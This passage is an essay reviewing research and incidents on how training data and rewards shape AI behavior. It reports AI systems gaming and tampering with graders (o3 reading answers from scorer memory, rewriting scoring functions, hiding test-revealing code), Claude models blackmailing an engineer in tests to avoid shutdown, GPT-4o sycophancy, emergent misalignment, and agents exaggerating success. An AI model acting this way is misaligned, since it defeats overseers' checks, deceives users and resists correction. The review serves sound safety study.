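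The first model trained on ordinary web text. For the second, the team used a blocklist to find material about AI, around 9% of the total, and replaced it with other web text. The third and fourth trained on ordinary web text plus about 1% extra documents, which other language models had written as news articles, lectures, research papers and film plots. These documents described AI systems in high-stakes situations, behaving badly in the third model's set and well in the fourth's.

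The team then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions and told it that it was an AI assistant. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the assistant's own goals. The bad option always offers something that would serve many different goals, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. The extra documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the team wrote none for the other 1,503. The table shows how often each base model chose the bad option:

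| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Material about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good documents helped the fourth model just as much in situations they did not cover, so it had not simply memorized answers. But the model in the first row, trained on the ordinary web, chose the bad option only slightly less often than the 50% expected by chance, which is discouraging for anyone who expects ordinary text to teach good conduct. Removing the material about AI helped, perhaps because what people write about AI is a worse guide for an assistant than what they write about each other. Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had also learned little about the considerations that make the bad options attractive.

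All four models then went through the same later training, on 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With a system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the bad option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The effect of the pretraining text therefore survived fairly standard later training.

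More surprisingly, after the later training, the model trained on bad examples chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing a lot of bad behavior early may make it easier for later training to target. But when the team added bad examples only near the end of base training, they did cause a lasting increase in how often the model chose the bad option. The effect of bad examples therefore depends on when they appear in training.

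Adding the good examples late worked almost as well as adding them throughout. A model that saw them only in the final 1% of base training chose the bad option 15.2% of the time after later training, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw about ten times as many, spread over the whole run. The drawback was a drop of two to four percentage points in average performance on seven tests of general ability. Developers can therefore improve an existing base model without training a new one from scratch. The result also means that a very small amount of late text outweighed whatever the other 99% had taught the model about how an AI should act, and someone else could presumably use the same method for worse ends.

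The test is limited because a model's choice between two described actions shows what it predicts an assistant would do, which may differ from what the model itself does over a long task with real tools. The team could afford only one training run of each kind and left out reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

### The pull of the pretraining text

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, offer a reason why early effects might last. They describe a language model as a way of compressing data, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. A model has limited capacity, so the datasets it learns from compete for it. In their theorem, one dataset is very large (pretraining), another is much smaller (training for good behavior), and a third is smaller still (some later fine-tuning). As the third grows, the model's fit to the first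 two gets worse at different rates:

rate of loss on the smaller dataset ≈ (size of larger / size of smaller) × rate of loss on the larger dataset

The relation holds up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues call this property elasticity and compare it to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weak spring much further than the stiff one. Tice and colleagues used about 550 billion tokens in base training and about 4 billion in the example conversations, so the fit to the conversations would worsen roughly 140 times as fast as the fit to the base training data.

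The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets together, but developers train on them one after another. The most recent data can then influence the model far more than its size would suggest, as the late documents did in the experiment by Tice and colleagues. The theorem also relies on an assumption about how often different pieces of text occur, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical weakness. The case for elasticity therefore depends mostly on experiments.

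In one experiment, researchers saved copies of a model at three points during its training on example answers. They then trained earlier copies on answers generated by later ones, and later copies on answers generated by earlier ones. Training later copies on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons across three models and three datasets. Some differences were large (0.227 against 0.323), but others were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721). Training loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean that the model changed more easily.

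In the other experiment, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 examples of unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples behaved better at first, but they got worse faster during the unsafe training and ended up worse. The decline was steep at the start and then levelled off, which the team interprets as the models returning quickly to their pretrained state and then moving away from it only slowly. They found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

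It is hard to tell from this whether a model is returning to its old behavior or only learning the new examples, because unsafe examples also push it toward that behavior. Training on harmless but unrelated material would distinguish the two explanations. Ji and colleagues cite earlier studies in which such training did weaken safety behavior, which supports their interpretation. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on their account and argues that the examples an aligned model predicts worst are the most likely to make it return to its old behavior.

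If a model tends to return to its pretrained state, a property called elasticity, the values it learned from human text should be harder for a narrow reward to corrupt, but also harder for careful moral training to improve.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Other experiments found that a small amount of training on a narrow task can change a model's behavior in almost every context. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the best-known case, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They trained a language model to write insecure code in answer to simple programming requests, and this led it to say that it wanted to harm humans or take over the world, though the training examples had no apparent connection with either goal. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Models trained to give wrong medical answers also behave harmfully in unrelated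 conversations. The effect can also be harmless, as when a model trained to use archaic names for birds says that the United States has 38 states.

Elasticity does not explain these results very well. If the narrow training had merely undone the model's earlier training in good behavior, the model should have returned to the varied output of a base model, which rarely includes plans for world domination. Instead, the model seems to have developed new behavior, even though the narrow training data concerned only code.

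Pretraining still affects where emergent misalignment appears. The misalignment is uneven, so the same model may answer one question badly and another well. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that they could predict a model's detailed alignment scores after narrow training from its internal activity on the test questions before that training. They also varied the learning schedule for one narrow dataset, but found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and stayed better behaved.

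Tice and colleagues report that pretraining on documents about good AI did not mitigate emergent misalignment. The model had kept its good answers through ordinary later training, but it could still lose them when trained on a narrow set of bad ones.

A developer is unlikely to choose to train a model on insecure code, but an imperfect reward can teach a similar lesson by accident. If the policy finds a gap in a check, training rewards it for exploiting that gap. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues cite evidence that learning such shortcuts can lead to deception, pretended compliance with training, and concealment of intent, and that some of these behaviors survived later safety training. In their explanation, the model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, and that lesson applies to any task with an evaluator. Tice and colleagues cite 2025 work by MacDiarmid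 and others as evidence that emergent misalignment can also arise in realistic later training.

A narrow measure is more dangerous for a language model than for a glass factory, because training on it can make the model behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect called emergent misalignment. Bonuses for heavy glass may lead a factory manager to make the glass too heavy, but they are unlikely to make him dishonest or destructive outside his job.

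One remedy, called inoculation prompting, changes only the request in the training examples. The examples contain the same insecure code, but the user now explicitly asks for it. According to Marks and colleagues, a model trained on these examples does not become broadly misaligned. Tice and colleagues list the method among the best current defences, together with steering a model's internal activity directly. Inoculation prompting leaves the reward and the code unchanged but limits the damage to the task where it began. The developer has to know which behavior to ask for.

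### Characters learned from text

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, explain these results with the persona selection model. To predict novels, interviews and forum arguments, a language model has to model the people in them, so it learns in pretraining to simulate an enormous number of characters. Later training refines one of these, the Assistant, which the model plays when it answers a user. On this account, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

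An invented example shows how a small amount of evidence could have such a large effect. Suppose a model starts out treating the Assistant as a careful helper with a probability of 99% and as a saboteur with a probability of 1%. Without a request for it, the helper puts a security hole in a program once in a thousand times, by accident, and the saboteur does so half the time. After a single example with a security hole, Bayes's rule gives the probability of the saboteur as:

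(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

A second example raises the probability of the saboteur to 99.96%. A saboteur also behaves badly outside programming, so the change shows up in other tasks too. But if the user asked for a security hole, and the helper and the saboteur would both supply one 90% of the time, the probability of the saboteur stays at 1%. If this account is right, that is roughly why inoculation prompting works. Marks and colleagues compare inoculation prompting to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. They think the strict version of the account, in which fine-tuning is only updating on evidence, is somewhat too strong for the data.

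The account also explains the experiment by Tice and colleagues as a case where documents about well-behaved AI systems changed which characters the model drew on when the prompt called for an AI assistant, and ordinary later training did not contradict them. Marks and colleagues also cite some evidence from inside a model. Wang and colleagues studied GPT-4o and identified a feature in its internal activity that strongly controls emergent misalignment. The same feature is active on quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining text. Amplifying the feature makes misaligned behavior more common, and suppressing it makes such behavior rarer.

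If this is right, step 4 is only partly correct. Later training does select from the characters that pretraining supplied, but a narrow dataset or a reward that can be exploited may be enough to make it select a malicious one.

Marks and colleagues say that behavior extremely unlike that of any person, fictional character or other persona in the pretraining data would count against their account. They discuss several awkward cases, such as a model that claims 9.11 is larger than 9.9, and attribute most of them to the model's limited ability to play a persona. This is plausible, but it also makes the account compatible with much of the evidence that might have refuted it. The account's predictions about training are easier to refute. It would be undermined if models became broadly malicious after training on bad code that users had asked for, or if examples with no information about character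 changed a model's values as much as examples with such information.

One experiment counts against the strictest version. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a user's message saying that a coin toss would decide between a harmless probability puzzle and a request for help with a mass poisoning, and cut the message off just before the result. The model gave an 88% probability to the outcome that led to the puzzle and 1% to the other. Across 50 variations, it consistently favored outcomes that led to tasks it preferred, while its base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal chances. The model was completing the user's words, so the Assistant's preferences had somehow affected text outside the Assistant's own turns. The researchers think the traits of one character may leak into everything the model writes, but they also consider whether the model itself has acquired preferences.

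They also describe a possibility that matters a lot for proxies. If a developer trains a model to keep users engaged, the model might learn to switch between characters according to which one holds a particular user's attention. Each character might be sincere and none would want engagement, but the system as a whole would pursue it through a simple mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Someone who examined only the characters would find nothing wrong.

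Marks and colleagues expect that greatly increasing later training would create more room for goals that belong to no character. They add that the account did not seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when developers substantially increased later training. This is an informal impression from people who find the account useful, and they say they are unsure how complete it is.

### Writing better examples into the text

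Anthropic has used these ideas to train its own models. In fictional tests, models from its Claude 4 family sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether later training had accidentally encouraged this, but concluded that the main cause was a gap in that training. Nearly all of the training for good behavior had used ordinary chat, while the tests gave the model tools and a job. Where the training gave no guidance, the model seems to have treated the situation as the start of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in that story would. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the test had a name other than Claude. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, adds that chat-based training lowered the rate of misbehavior only slightly in a smaller model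 and soon stopped helping.

The team tried the obvious fix of training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but misbehavior on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. The result was even worse when they selected the transcripts with the reward model that Anthropic used for RLHF. Kutasov and colleagues believe this reward model was poorly calibrated on what good behavior looks like in such situations. This is a fairly clear case of a learned score that worked well in ordinary chats but failed outside them.

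Misbehavior fell to about 3% when the transcripts showed the model discussing its ethical obligations as well as doing the right thing, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much data. The team got the same result from a much smaller dataset in which the model faced no temptation itself and instead advised users on their ethical dilemmas. The quality of the advice mattered a lot, since leaving out a final step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution better, raised the rate from about 1% to 19%.

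This is good evidence that a model can carry moral reasoning from one kind of situation to another, because it would be very hard to explain if the model had learned only a list of forbidden acts. A comparison between two finished models also supports this conclusion. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on situations resembling the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it. But it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training, so that training had made the test a poor measure of how it behaved elsewhere.

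Kutasov and colleagues also tried documents instead of conversations. They trained base models on discussions of the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AI systems, then on ordinary chat data. In the best case, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many of them described a character setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation. The team is unsure whether that content mattered or whether any stories about kind AI systems would have worked as well.

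The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, and the models that had started out better stayed better. But the test was limited because the training rewarded harmlessness, which the documents also encouraged. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to hack its reward in an environment that encourages it, where a narrow proxy conflicts with the values learned from text. In a separate report on having AI systems research fixes for alignment failures, Anthropic says it did not test whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

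Models trained on the documents also gave different answers to "what does Claude think?" and "what do you think?" This difference remained even in Opus 4.5. A model can apparently learn a detailed description of a good character without fully treating it as a description of itself.

OpenAI's follow-up study, *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, examines the hypothesis that AI agents come to behave as their training text suggests they will. (Midtraining is a late stage of base training on specially chosen data.) The results were mixed. Documents about good AI helped in chat, especially early in reinforcement learning, and in some agent tests that the documents clearly targeted. They did not broadly improve results on tests of scheming, meaning covert action against a model's overseers. In most settings, documents about bad AI helped as much as documents about good AI.

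That last finding fits poorly with the idea of role models. It is consistent with the odd result for Tice and colleagues' third model, and it may mean that the documents work mainly by making ideas such as deception and oversight prominent, which later training can attach to the right behavior. If so, pretraining supplies concepts more than values, and the later training still has to be good.

Rewards can also spread good behavior. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios targeting beneficial traits improved OpenAI models on dozens of measures, including in areas outside the training, and that the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is the reverse of emergent misalignment, and it supports the optimists' view. A reward does not have to cover every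 case if the model generalizes correctly from the cases it does cover, but it is hard to predict how the model will generalize.

### Predicting what else will change

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied how training a model on one of 66 values from Anthropic's constitution changes its behavior on the others. Training on even good values can have bad side effects. For example, they cite a finding by Ibrahim and colleagues that training models to be more empathetic can make them more likely to promote conspiracy theories.

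They trained four base models, with between 7 and 32 billion parameters, on one value at a time. For one set of experiments they used 4,000 preference pairs per value, and for another they used example answers. They then gave the trained models more than 11,000 situations in which two values recommend different actions. If a is the share of cases in which a model followed some value before training, and a′ is the share afterwards, the effect on that value is:

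(a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the share rose, and (a′ − a) / a if it fell

A rise from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5 because it closes half of the remaining gap. A fall from 60% to 30% counts as −0.5. This gave a grid showing how training on each of the 49 values with enough preference data affected all 66 values.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict the grid before any of this training. Comparing the values' written descriptions, the most obvious method, hardly worked. Training for one value might be expected to strengthen values that sound similar, but the similarity of the descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with the real effects. The best methods compared the model's internal activity when it applied each value in context, and reached 0.45. Methods like these could reach at most about 0.89, because they assume that training for one value affects a second exactly as training for the second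 affects the first.

A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the pattern unexplained. The descriptions may have predicted poorly partly because a standard program measured how similar they were. A thoughtful person or a strong language model might do better with the same descriptions. Even so, the result is a warning for anyone who relies on a written constitution. Developers choose values by reading and discussing descriptions of them, and the measured similarity between descriptions predicts very little about how training on one value will affect the others.

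Liu and colleagues measured which values lay close together in each model's internal representations. The patterns were similar across the four base models and two training methods, with an average correlation of 0.84. They call this initial evidence that different models share a value space. The most likely source is the human text that all the models learned from, although the experiment did not compare the pattern with how values relate to one another in people.

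This is some of the better evidence that pretraining shapes what later training does, which supports the optimistic argument. Rewarding one value changes others too, partly according to how the model learned to relate them in pretraining. Liu and colleagues also found that models trained on lists of more similar values tended to withstand adversarial prompts better. A developer might therefore be tempted to drop the values that fit badly with the rest of a list. The people who cared most about those values would then lose out, much as the Prussian peasants did.

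## Observations of deployed systems

Experiments on small models do not show whether released systems fail in the same ways. Released systems are larger, and people use them in ways that no experimenter planned, which sometimes reveals problems nobody was looking for. But nobody controls the conditions. Developers change several things at once, choose what to disclose, and seldom report how often a system behaved well. An incident can therefore prove that a failure is possible without showing what caused it or how often it happens.

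### What user ratings did to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear even when this was inaccurate or against their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

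OpenAI trains its ChatGPT models with several rewards at once, for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that users like, and that follow the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave. The relative weights of these rewards shape the finished model. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI considers this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor answers that agree with them.

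The update also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of a user. Each change looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that pass separate tests can fail in combination. As a hypothetical example, suppose an honest answer scores 1.0 on the primary reward and 0.2 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.7. Suppose also that each of three changes in effect moves a fifth of the total weight from the primary reward to user approval.

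| Changes made | Weight on approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| One | 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| Two | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Three | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.66 |

A developer who tested each change alone would find the honest answer comfortably ahead every time.

OpenAI's checks before release mostly went well. The new version did well on the standard test questions, which cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Safety tests mainly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they would not have caught a model that flattered well-meaning users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although the Model Spec discourages it and staff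 had discussed the risk for some time.

The user trial was a poor check because it measured the model partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the new reward had trained the model to raise. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both the reward and the trial. The gold-reward experiments have the same weakness when the gold model shares the proxy's mistakes.

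OpenAI weighed the favorable numbers against the testers' unease and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer a choice of default personalities, because no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. In a fuller account on May 2, it said it would also test for sycophancy before each release, let volunteers try some models early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would block a release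 over problems with behavior, such as deception or personality, even if it could not measure them well and the user trials looked good.

The episode is evidence about the difference between what a model represents and what it pursues. OpenAI's updates consist of further training on a pretrained model, so the flattering and balanced versions very probably drew on the same human text, which did not prevent the change. But the system prompt's quick effect suggests that the later training had changed the model's default behavior without removing its ability to answer more honestly.

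Optimists can cite OpenAI's account that a broader reward had restrained the narrow one until the company weakened the broader one. If that account is right, the case favors rich rewards over a simple count of approval. The evidence isn't firm, because OpenAI changed several things together and published no experiment that separated their effects.

### How closely this resembles the forest

The update follows the course of a narrow-indicator failure, but on a very different timescale.

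| | German forestry | GPT-4o update |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Saleable timber | User ratings, added to other rewards |
| What it left out | Fodder, bark, grazing, the renewal of the soil | Honesty, and the user's interests after the conversation |
| Early results | More wood and revenue | Good test scores and a favorable user trial |
| Sign of failure | A poor second crop, decades later | Complaints and early usage, within days |
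| Correction | Nest boxes and ant colonies, with mixed results | The previous model, restored in about four days |

The difference is partly physical. OpenAI had kept a copy of the old model, but foresters could not restore the old soil. Spruce also grows slowly, while ChatGPT produced millions of conversations in a weekend.

The other difference is whose complaints counted. The peasants noticed their losses immediately too, but the state could ignore them because its revenue was rising. ChatGPT's users, many of whom disliked the flattery, had influence because they were the customers. People outside the conversation don't have that influence. If a chatbot fuels a user's anger at a brother, the brother can't rate the response, and the user may well give it a thumbs-up.

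One remedy is to give weight to long-term satisfaction, which adds another indicator, as Soviet planners kept doing. Another is to let testers stop a release because something feels wrong, which relies on tacit knowledge. In this case the testers' unease was better evidence than the measurements, though one case can't show that it usually will be.

A milder habit lasted longer than blatant flattery, which was easy to notice. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes models that, starting with GPT-5.1, increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. No test score fell, and the habit grew over several model generations before OpenAI traced it to its source. As Rogero (2026), who writes for MIRI, summarizes in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a reward model that OpenAI had built to encourage a "Nerdy" personality gave higher scores to answers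 that mentioned such creatures. Models trained with it mentioned them more, and OpenAI then used some of their answers to train new models.

References to goblins are harmless, but the same process could spread a more serious habit that is harder to recognize, such as a slight tendency to overstate certainty. The quick correction of GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to how soon developers would find a subtler fault.

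### Leaderboards as targets

User approval also enters training through public rankings. Chatbot Arena, a website that opened in 2023, lets anyone type a question and vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. The site fits the votes with a Bradley-Terry model like the one behind reward models, but it scores whole language models instead of individual answers. A model that leads another by 100 points is predicted to win about 64% of the votes between them. Developers advertise their rankings and the press follows them, so the score has become a target as well as a measurement.

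*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million Chatbot Arena contests and found that some developers tested many private versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4 in April 2025, and Google had 10 between January and March. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

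Picking the best of several scores is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, and part of the gain is luck. Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. The operator, Arena, correctly replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. But a developer who is allowed to discard the lower score benefits from this noise.

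Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about how much testing several versions of a model raises its score. Singh and colleagues describe their simulation inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions vary. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new votes arrive.

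A rough calculation suggests that luck alone would raise the best score only slightly. The duplicated model's scores had a margin of error of about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of about 10. The best of 27 identical copies would on average score two standard errors, or 20 points, too high. A model with a 20-point lead is expected to win only 53% of the votes. New votes on the published version would gradually correct the error.

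The other part of the gain comes from versions that voters really do prefer, so new votes don't correct it. Singh and colleagues tried two versions of a larger model, and one scored 38 points above the other, with nine models ranked between them. The operator sees no problem in this and, according to The Decoder, said that helping models suit the preferences of millions of people is a good thing.

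Whether Chatbot Arena's votes make a good objective depends on what they leave out. The voters tend to be developers, and they ask many puzzle and mathematics questions. Singh and colleagues mention a sample of 33,000 conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Of the questions asked in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

To test the effect of training on Arena data, researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of Arena examples. They then measured how often each version beat a small Llama model on 500 difficult Arena questions, with GPT-4o as the judge, and how well each did on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

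| Share of Arena examples | Wins on Arena questions | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training greatly improved the model's score on the Arena questions but not on MMLU. Arena responds that these questions are a fixed set with no human votes, so the result doesn't show that the model would improve similarly on the live site. The experiment also doesn't show that users would be worse off. The flat MMLU score means only that the training did not make the model more knowledgeable, and some of the improvement on Arena questions may be real.

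The Llama 4 dispute shows more clearly what voters reward. Meta's Maverick model reached second place on the leaderboard in what Meta called an experimental chat version. The Decoder (2025), a news site about AI, reports that this version's answers were longer, more heavily formatted and full of emoticons. When the leaderboard's operator adjusted the scores for length and formatting, it fell to fifth. The standard version, which Meta had released for general use, ranked 32nd.

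The operator said that Meta should have made clear that it had customized the model to suit human preference. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions, and blamed uneven early performance on implementations that needed time to stabilize. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later said in an interview reported by The Decoder that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. By September 2025, LMArena, as the site then called itself, had a policy of listing only generally available models.

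The Decoder warns that score differences between models are often marginal, so the fall from 2nd to 32nd may reflect a smaller gap than it appears to. The case also differs from GPT-4o's because most users never received the version that Meta had tuned for voters, so its style did not harm them. The tuning instead distorted the public record of how good the released model was, much as Soviet targets had distorted production statistics.

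### Back to explicit checks

Verifiable rewards are narrower than user ratings and leaderboard votes, which come from people who can respond to anything they notice in an answer. Developers now rely on verifiable rewards to train models for mathematics, programming and long tasks with tools, though they seldom disclose how much of a model's training uses them.

Persuasive writing can't sway an automated check, but Wang and colleagues argue that such checks still lose information, because a check on the final answer gives the same score to a valid proof and to a fabricated argument that reaches the correct answer. A pass-or-fail check supplies at most one bit of information about each attempt. Any other quality a user might want in the work has to come from other rewards or from what the model learned earlier.

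METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives early evidence of how models trained this way behave. METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, gave OpenAI's o3 tasks in programming and AI research. In one task, o3 had to write fast code to run on a graphics processor. Its code searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled the mechanism that would have timed it properly. In another task, o3 replaced the scoring function with one that always reported success.

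Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the designers did not intend. It appeared in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large set of tasks. On a second set, where o3 could see the whole scoring function, it was more than 43 times as common, which implies about 30% of runs. On one task, o3 did it every time. METR found many of these cases by hand or with a crude monitor, so it may have missed others. The figures come from an earlier version of o3, but METR saw similar behavior in the released version.

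Older examples of reward hacking involved systems that could not identify what their designers intended. One program learned to steer a boat in a video game and went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, but it had no concept of a race. By contrast, o3 can often identify when a hack departs from the user's intention. METR asked it ten times whether its plan for the graphics task followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, however, it consistently answered that its hack was what the user wanted.

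Rogero reprints METR's results for one task, in which changing the instructions made little difference to how often o3 planned to cheat. The model planned to cheat in 80% of runs under the original instructions, 80% when asked not to cheat, 95% when asked to use only methods that the designer likely intended, and 70% when told that the work would help researchers fight Alzheimer's disease and asked not to take shortcuts. With only 20 runs for each wording, the differences could easily be chance.

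These results fit poorly with Garriga-Alonso's view that models do what their developers intend. He relied partly on a trading experiment in which instructions against misconduct nearly eliminated it. In METR's tests, a model understood the request and could describe the violation, but usually committed it anyway. METR was not using the score to train the model, so it interprets the behavior as a habit learned in earlier training, where similar tricks had presumably raised the score.

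A second explanation is that o3 treated the task as a game in which clever tricks are allowed. METR considers this possible, and admits that the Alzheimer's story was contrived enough that the model could recognize it as fiction. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial reason to cheat, but METR knows of only one who cheated the way o3 did. They had simpler ways to cheat, though, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

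Rogero also describes a study that gives more direct evidence about the cause. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI, gave o3 information about what users, developers and the automatic grader preferred, and examined cases where these preferences conflicted. As training progressed, o3 increasingly favored the grader. Rogero also cites work by Thaman linking reinforcement learning to higher rates of reward hacking. An association across models can have other causes, but together with the o3 result it suggests that optimizing explicit scores can teach a model to attend to the scorer.

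By June 2026, cheating had become common enough to spoil the measurement of what a model could do. METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that would reveal the secret tests. The estimate depended on how METR scored such attempts:

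| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure |

METR regards none of these figures as robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and leaving out the cheating also removed all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR adds that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so Sol's rate could change with either.

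OpenAI reviewed the post before METR published it and had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

Rogero collects similar cases from other developers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 attempted reward hacking in about 80% of runs on an early version of one METR test. The software company Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a programming benchmark. The reviewer judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus 4.8 had found an existing solution instead of working one out. The most serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents attacked the model repository Hugging Face. Rogero describes the attack as an apparent attempt to cheat on the tests the agents had been given.

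MIRI has long argued that this kind of failure is to be expected, and a list of failures doesn't show how often they occur. Whether some cases count as failures also depends on what the user wanted. Finding an existing fix is cheating in a test of problem solving, but a programmer with a broken product might be delighted by it. Studies also disagree on whether the problem grows with ability. Rogero cites one that found less reward hacking in more capable models, and others that found the opposite for most developers.

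Even so, these cases are stronger evidence against step 4 of the optimistic argument than the GPT-4o episode. A chatbot's flattery might result from a mistake about what would help someone. But a model whose output states that its plan violates the user's intention, and which then carries out that plan, has the relevant information and does not act on it. Training on such hacks can also spread bad behavior to unrelated tasks, as the experiments on later training showed.

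### Values in ordinary conversations

Test environments resemble the settings where models learn to pursue high scores, so they may make models look worse than they are in everyday use. Anthropic's *Values in the Wild* (2025) examined 700,000 conversations with its model Claude from one week in February 2025. The researchers used a language model to select about 308,000 conversations that called for more than plain facts, and to label the values Claude expressed in them.

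The result was a list of 3,307 values, far longer than any planner's set of indicators. The most common values, such as helpfulness, professionalism and transparency, suit an assistant. Others depended on the subject. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries in relationship advice and accuracy in discussions of disputed history. In 28.2% of conversations, it strongly supported the values the user expressed. It reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. In a few conversations, Claude expressed values such as dominance, which Anthropic attributed mostly to users who had tricked the model into dropping its usual behavior.

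This supports the claim that a trained model can draw on a wide range of human concerns and fit them to the situation, even though nobody listed them in advance. It would be hard to produce this variety with a reward that measured only a few features of an answer.

However, the study measures what Claude expressed in words, and a language model assigned the labels. A response labeled as strong support for a user's values could be good advice or flattery. Researchers applying the same method to GPT-4o during the last weekend of April 2025 would probably have found plenty of empathy, encouragement and respect. To tell whether the advice was good, researchers would have to track what happened to the people who took it.

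Coding sessions are easier to check, because a claim that a program works is either true or false. Rogero reports that Transluce, a research organization, analyzed real sessions between programmers and AI agents, looking for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened the processes meant to review their work. Both behaviors were common, and nearly 2% of the sessions contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. The collections of incidents tend to obscure the fact that the great majority of sessions contained nothing so serious, but at that rate a million sessions would include almost 20,000 severe cases.

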